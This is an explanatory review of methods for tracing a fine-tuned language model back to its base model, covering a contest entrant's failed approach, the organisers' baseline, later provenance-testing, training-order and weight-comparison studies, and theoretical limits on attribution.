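Joseph Lucas had about a week for the contest after helping to run another competition at DEF CON. In *An Unsuccessful Approach to LLM Attribution*, he writes that he expected fine-tuning to change a model's output mainly on text resembling the fine-tuning data, which was probably ordinary language. He reasoned that a strange enough prompt should therefore produce similar output from a fine-tuned model and its base. His program generated strings of 16 to 64 random letters, digits, punctuation marks and spaces.

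He compared outputs by Jaro similarity, a measure used for matching misspelled names in official records. Yancey (2005), in *Evaluating String Comparator Performance for Record Linkage*, gives the formula for two strings of lengths m and n:

J = (1/3) × (c/m + c/n + (c − t)/c)

Here c is the number of characters the strings have in common. A character counts only if its positions in the two strings differ by less than half the length of the longer string. The number t is half the number of common characters that are out of order, rounded down. If c is 0, J is 0.

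Yancey's example compares "barnes" with "anderson". They share five characters, a, r, n, e and s. In "anderson" these occur in the order a, n, e, r, s, so three are out of place and t is 1. The similarity is (1/3) × (5/6 + 5/8 + 4/5), or about 0.75, which is high for two different names. A stricter measure, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, gives 0.25.

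Lucas first tried to find one string that would separate all the base models. For each random string, he collected an output from all twelve, calculated the similarity of every pair, and noted the highest and the median. A good string had low values for both. This search used only the base models, so it didn't hurt his ranking. If it had worked, he could have attributed all twelve fine-tuned models with one query each. When he sent them a promising string, one output exactly matched a base model's, but the others were too different to pair with any confidence.

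This search didn't check whether a base model would produce similar output if given the same string again. When models choose their words at random, twelve outputs can differ by chance. Searching many strings for the most varied outputs will therefore tend to find some that varied by chance, as well as some that really separate the models. A better search would have looked for strings whose outputs differed between models but stayed similar across repeated runs of the same model.

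He then sent about fifty random strings to all 24 models, recorded the most similar pairs each time, and chose the pairs with the highest scores as his final answers. He got three right, using 843 queries in total. The fifty strings account for about 600 of those, so his earlier attempts probably used most of the rest.

The choice of measure may have contributed to the poor result. The GPT-2 output that Lucas prints begins with a copy of the prompt, which takes up 19 of its 53 characters. If he compared outputs in that form, two outputs of that length with nothing else in common would still have scored 0.57. Shorter outputs would have scored higher, because the copied prompt would make up a larger share of the text. Some of his pairs may therefore have matched mainly because of their length.

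### The organisers' baseline

The organisers also used random strings, but they collected far more text and compared much less of each continuation. For every string, Merkhofer and colleagues obtained 100 continuations from each model and recorded only the first character of each. They attributed each fine-tuned model to the base model with the most similar distribution of first characters. This method attributed six models correctly.

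They generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for likely sequences instead of choosing words at random. Beam search keeps several partial sequences at each step and finally selects the one with the highest overall probability, according to Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*. The simplest method, taking the most probable word at every step, can miss a more probable sequence that starts with a less probable word.

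Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "my" a probability of 0.4. The best word after "the" has a probability of 0.4, so the sequence has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The best word after "my" has a probability of 0.9, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Taking the most probable word each time produces the sequence beginning with "the", but a beam search that keeps two sequences finds the more probable one beginning with "my". Beam search can also return several sequences, which is how one prompt can yield 100 continuations. Ordinary beam search involves no random choices, so repeating it with the same model and prompt gives the same list.

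The next table shows how comparing first characters works, again with invented numbers. It gives counts of the first characters of 100 continuations of one random string.

| First character | Fine-tuned model | Base model A | Base model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 35 | 20 |
| ( | 20 | 20 | 70 |

One way to measure the difference is to add up the gaps in each row and halve the total, which gives the number of continuations that would have to change for the two columns to match. For base model A this is (5 + 5 + 0)/2 = 5, and for base model B it is (40 + 10 + 50)/2 = 50. The fine-tuned model is much closer to A. The organisers combined evidence from many strings but do not say which measure they used.

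Recording only the first character discards nearly all of the text, including phrases that might identify a model. But it leaves few categories to count, so 100 continuations show their distribution in fair detail. It also allows comparisons between models that divide text into different tokens.

The baseline's 500,000 queries would mean about 417 random strings if the figure counts each continuation from the twelve fine-tuned models, or about half as many strings if it also counts those from the base models. Either way, the imagined adversary would probably have noticed so many queries. Merkhofer and colleagues used the baseline to judge the contest's difficulty and did not share it with entrants.

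Entrants could not have copied it exactly, because the contest's interface always chose words at random at the fixed temperature. They could have sent the same string 100 times and counted the first characters, if the interface didn't return the same continuation every time. Random sampling would have made those counts less precise. If half of a model's continuations begin with a certain letter, the count in a sample of 100 will typically be off by about five.

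### Why the random strings gave different results

Lucas and the organisers started from almost the same idea, but he identified three models correctly using a few noisy samples, while they identified six using many more queries. The organisers also used beam search instead of random sampling and compared first characters instead of whole outputs. Any of these differences could explain their higher score, and with only twelve models, a gap of three could also be partly luck.

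Changing one thing at a time would separate the causes. Applying Jaro similarity to the beam-search continuations would test the measure, and counting first characters in randomly sampled text would test the effect of beam search. Repeating either experiment with 50, 500 and 5,000 strings would show how much the extra queries helped. If the measure explains much of the difference, an investigator could get better results by changing it, without sending more queries.

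More queries would not have solved model 6, which had no base model on the list. The organisers' baseline and Dhanani and Rafi's single classifier always named the closest base model, so neither could have scored more than eleven. An investigator could run either method on models known to be unrelated to any on the list, and use their similarity scores to set a cut-off for answering "None".

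## Later experiments on tracing a fine-tuned model to its base

Foley and colleagues worked directly on the contest's task in *Matching Pairs*. They used ten base models, essentially the contest's list without the two largest, GPT-J and the bigger BLOOM. They chose ten fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, one for each base. Most of these were new, such as a GPT-Neo model fine-tuned on Beatles lyrics. Random guessing would average one correct answer out of ten.

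The experiments covered two levels of investigator knowledge. At both levels, the investigator could only send prompts to the ten fine-tuned models and read the responses. With "universal" knowledge, the investigator also had expert study of the base models, access to their probabilities, and a second set of ten fine-tuned models with known bases to use as training examples. With "restricted" knowledge, the investigator could only prompt the base models and read their responses. Contest entrants were closer to the universal level, since they could download the base models.

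Like Dhanani and Rafi, they trained one yes-or-no classifier per base model. Each classifier was a version of BERT that took a prompt and a response as input, and each "yes" about a fine-tuned model's response counted as a vote for that classifier's base model. The most successful classifiers were trained only on the base models' responses.

Foley and colleagues describe the final vote count in two ways. In the text, they choose the base model with the most votes for a given fine-tuned model, but in their formula they choose the fine-tuned model with the most votes for a given base model. The formula requires several fine-tuned models to compare, and an investigator may have only one.

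| Method | Knowledge | Correct (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Universal | 1 |
| Decision tree of hand-made clues | Universal | 5 |
| Classifiers trained on other fine-tuned models | Universal | 6 |
| Exact matches between responses | Restricted | 5 |
| Classifiers trained on base models, hand-picked prompts | Restricted | 6 |
| The same, trained first on 10,000 general prompts | Restricted | 8 |

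Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the text's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens in a text. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4, for example, has a perplexity of 4. Foley and colleagues expected the true base model to have the lowest perplexity on a fine-tuned model's responses. But repetitive text is easy to predict, whichever model generated it, and the method did no better than chance.

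The decision tree based on Aggarwal's clues failed when different models behaved alike. For example, DialoGPT and the fine-tuned DistilGPT2 both answered in short sentences. The best classifiers missed only the descendants of DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 XL. Contest entrants also found the GPT-2 family hard.

With the same hand-picked prompts, classifiers trained with and without fine-tuned examples each got six right. The highest score came at the restricted level, where no fine-tuned examples were used, but the two extra correct answers came after additional training on general prompts. Foley and colleagues give a possible reason why leaving out fine-tuned examples could help, which is that each one also carries traces of its own fine-tuning that act as noise.

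### Prompts and fine-tuning data

Foley and colleagues took the general prompts from the Pile, a large public text collection. They trained on varying numbers of these prompts, first alone and then followed by further training on the hand-picked set.

| General prompts | Correct, general prompts alone | Correct, with hand-picked prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | 5 |
| 500 | 1 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6 |
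| 2,000 | 6 | 7 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 8 |
| 6,000 | 4 | 8 |
| 8,000 | 2 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 8 |

More general prompts did not reliably help on their own. The jump from one correct answer to six and the fall to two come from single runs on ten models, so 2,000 may not be the best number of prompts. The hand-picked prompts, which drew on unusual material in each base model's training data, scored higher in every row.

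In a separate experiment, Foley and colleagues fine-tuned DistilGPT2 and Multilingual MiniLM themselves, varying the material, its quantity and the number of passes through it. They measured the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The kind of data used for fine-tuning mattered more than the amount of fine-tuning. MiniLM remained fairly easy to recognise after training on product reviews in several languages, which resembled its original training data, but it became much harder to recognise after training on Tajik, a language absent from that data.

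DistilGPT2 was hard to recognise regardless of the fine-tuning data or the length of training. Foley and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the model's original training data, which was mostly English web text. That explanation is less convincing for the fine-tuning data that consisted of English film reviews, and the best classifiers had already failed on a different model fine-tuned from DistilGPT2. The classifier for DistilGPT2 may instead have been poor.

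Comparing these results with the contest scores does not show progress. The fine-tuned models were different, and every one had its base on the list, so "None" was never the correct answer. Even for similar models, a score of eight out of ten is consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

### An earlier study of fine-tuned models

Before the contest, Diwan, Chakravorty and Shafiq (2021), in *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild*, tried to identify which fine-tuned model had generated a text. They collected about 400,000 comments from a Reddit forum whose 108 users were all bots. Each bot was a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 500,000 posts and comments from a different Reddit community.

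The best classifier reached 46% precision and 43% recall, and the right bot was among its top ten guesses about 70% of the time. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. Letting the classifier decline to answer raised precision to about 87% and lowered recall to 27%.

All 108 bots had the same base model, so the classifier relied on what fine-tuning had added, such as the vocabulary of conspiracy theorists or stock traders. In the contest, those additions distracted from the traces of the base model. Diwan and colleagues also found that the bots' vocabularies overlapped with one another more than those of the human communities they imitated did, which suggests that the bots had kept words from GPT-2's original training.

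### Comparing the next word

By 2025, researchers were testing black-box attribution on hundreds of models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send short random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parents, and compare only the next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. They measure the similarity of two models as the proportion of prompts on which their next tokens match.

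Two unrelated models will agree on some prompts, so the test also needs control models that are not the suspect's parents. It reports a match only if the most similar candidate agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every other model does. For two proportions a and b, each measured on T prompts, the standard calculation is

z = (a − b) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

where m is the average of a and b. Suppose a candidate agrees with the suspect on 52% of prompts and a control on 50%. With 1,000 prompts, z is about 0.9, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 prompts, the same gap gives a z of about 2.8, which would arise by chance about once in 400 tests.

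This test returns "None" if a control is the most similar model or the leading candidate's advantage is too small. Nikolić and colleagues tried it on two collections from Hugging Face, one with ten original models of one to four billion weights and the other with 57 smaller ones. The collections also contained 483 fine-tuned or otherwise derived models. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90–95% and recall was 80–90%. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagreed gave similar results with about 500 prompts.

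Extra prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to detect slight similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls had a larger effect. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included specialised models for subjects such as medicine and programming.

Five hundred prompts for each of twelve models would take 6,000 queries, far more than Ding's 168. The method also assumes that a model always returns its most likely token. If it doesn't, the investigator must repeat each prompt to find the most common answer, which could take many repetitions at the contest's temperature of 3.0. Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method against an operator who knew about it and altered the model's output to defeat it.

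A more basic weakness is that models trained separately on similar data can behave alike. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two separately trained models from the open Pythia family, one trained on the Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicate texts removed. The two models agreed on 79.8% of next tokens, while one of them agreed with its fine-tuned descendant on only 77.1%. Nikolić and colleagues' calculation, with their original controls, wrongly indicated that the two models were related. This is an extreme case, since the training data was almost identical, but the contest also included base models trained on the Pile.

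*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related statistical method that returns a set of possible relatives instead of a single parent. The method repeatedly looks for a model unusually similar to the suspect model and moves it into the set, stopping when no such model remains. It is designed to include every true relative with a confidence level chosen in advance. For a descendant of GPT-2, it might return several members of the GPT-2 family instead of guessing one.

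### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test avoids false matches between models trained on similar data by using the order in which a base model saw its training texts. Developers normally shuffle these texts, and a model tends to memorise the ones it saw later in training better than the earlier ones. A fine-tuned descendant should keep some of this pattern, but a model trained separately on the same texts should not, because it would normally have seen them in a different order.

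The investigator takes passages from the base model's training data and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. To correct for passages that would score highly under any model, the investigator subtracts the scores of an unrelated reference model. The last step is to calculate the rank correlation between the adjusted scores and the passages' positions in training.

The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it detectable. With n passages, the correlation varies randomly by about 1/√n. A true correlation of 0.01 is therefore about the same size as the noise with 10,000 passages, but about ten times the noise with a million.

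Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 models from OLMo, another open family. Each test produces a p-value, the chance of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the suspect model were independent. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for 25 of the 29 Pythia models and below one in 10,000 for all the OLMo models. Six models trained on neither of the Pythia data orders all had p-values above 0.1, as expected.

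The test also exposed an apparent labelling error. Pythia's documentation described one model as trained on the version of the Pile without duplicates, but its output matched the training order of the full version, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

The four weakest Pythia results all came from the smallest models, which have 1.4 billion weights. Three of those models had also become much worse at predicting the original training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that an operator could evade the test this way only by damaging the model. The damage may matter little to an operator who needs the model for a narrow purpose, such as writing social media posts.

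The method requires the training order, which many developers do not publish. A developer who suspects theft could use it privately, but an outside investigator could not apply it to every model on a list like the contest's. It also works best when the interface reveals token probabilities. If the interface returns only text, the investigator can prompt the model with the start of a training passage and check whether it produces the correct next token. On an OLMo model, this test gave a p-value of about 0.00016, but it took three million prompts with one reply each, which the adversary imagined in the contest would almost certainly have noticed.

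Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from text it had already produced, without prompting it. One method counted phrases that the text shared with different parts of the training data, and it needed several hundred thousand tokens. A second needed only a few hundred tokens but involved retraining copies of the base model on the last portion of its training data in new orders. In experiments with very small models, the second method stopped working when the fine-tuning set had 1% as many documents as the original training set. Short posts from an influence campaign are therefore still much harder to trace than a model that answers prompts.

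### Reading the weights

Tracing ancestry is easier if both models' weights are available. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compare weights without running either model. Their method applies to models built from residual blocks, each of which calculates a correction and adds it to its input. One table of weights, W_in, turns the input into values for a set of internal units, and another, W_out, turns those values into the correction.

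Multiplying the tables gives a square table, M = W_out × W_in. In trained models, M has a strong component along its diagonal, the line from top left to bottom right. Unrelated models share this feature, so it is not evidence of ancestry. Thakur and Khoury remove it by subtracting the average diagonal value from every diagonal entry. For example, if M has rows (−3, 1) and (2, −1), the average is −2, and the remainder has rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1). They then compute the cosine similarity between two models' remainders for each block and average the results. Related models should score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

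A test with small versions of GPT-2 compared 21 related pairs and 24 unrelated pairs. Every related pair scored at least 0.855, and no unrelated pair scored above 0.004. Another test compared Meta's LLaMA-2 with ten public models of the same shape. Two descendants scored above 0.99, while a third, which had extensive further training on code, scored 0.336. The seven unrelated models all scored below 0.001.

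Someone hiding a stolen model might shuffle its internal units or rescale their values, which changes the weights but not the output. Neither affects the score, because any change to W_in requires an opposite change to W_out, and the two cancel when multiplied. In a small experimental network, a deliberate attack on the score lowered it to the threshold for unrelated models while reducing performance by only 1.5%. Lowering the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

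The score can only compare models with the same number of blocks and the same width, and it does not show which model is the ancestor. It is also near zero for a model trained from scratch to imitate another's output, since the imitation inherits no weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes another weight-based method, which separates families of models and then looks for finer differences between models with a shared base. These methods would not have helped in the contest, because the interface hid the fine-tuned models' weights.

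### Theoretical limits

In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024), Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle ask whether attribution from text is possible even in principle. They treat a model as the set of all texts it can produce. An observer receives an endless sequence of texts from one model and must eventually settle on the correct model. Every text the model can produce appears at least once, but an adversary chooses their order and how often each is repeated.

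Identifying a model from its texts can be impossible when there are infinitely many possible models. For example, one model might be able to write any number of x's, while each of the others has a maximum length. However many texts the observer has seen, they could have come from the unlimited model or from one whose maximum is slightly longer than the longest text so far. If the list of models is finite and each can produce a different set of texts, the observer can eventually identify the right one.

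The argument most relevant to the contest concerns a finite list of models that can produce exactly the same texts with different probabilities. In an example from Cebrian and colleagues, two models can each write any number of x's. The first writes "x" and "xx" 37.5% of the time each, while the second writes "x" 62.5% of the time and "xx" 12.5% of the time. An adversary can present each text once, in order of length, which produces the same sequence for both models.

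The proof depends on the adversary controlling the sequence. If the observer could draw 100 texts at random and check whether more than half were "x", they would answer correctly over 99% of the time. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples could reveal the difference, but they also argue that failure with unlimited data implies failure with the smaller samples available in practice. That does not follow, because a small random sample can contain frequency information that an adversary has removed from an endless sequence.

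An investigator in a contestant's position can send the same prompt repeatedly and count how often each answer appears, as long as the interface samples the answers independently. Being able to choose the prompts also helps, because the investigator can look for ones on which the candidate base models differ most. A short list of candidates makes this search practical.

Cebrian and colleagues also estimate how many models an investigator might have to consider. They count one possible fine-tuned version for every pairing of an open model with a public dataset, which gives more than 30,000 candidates by 2025, a number that doubles about every six months. But contestants had to identify only the base model, so thousands of versions of GPT-2 would all have had the same correct answer.

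The contest was also harder than their finite case because its list contained only possible parents of the source model, whereas they assume that the exact source is listed. Fine-tuning can change any of the frequencies an investigator measures, and no theorem guarantees that a recognisable part of the base model will survive. Experiments suggest that it usually does. In those by Nikolić and colleagues, for example, the true parent was the most similar model in about nine cases out of ten.

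The theoretical argument applies better to an influence campaign whose operator publishes only selected posts. The investigator cannot choose the prompts or ask for more samples, and the operator can discard any text that might reveal which model produced it.
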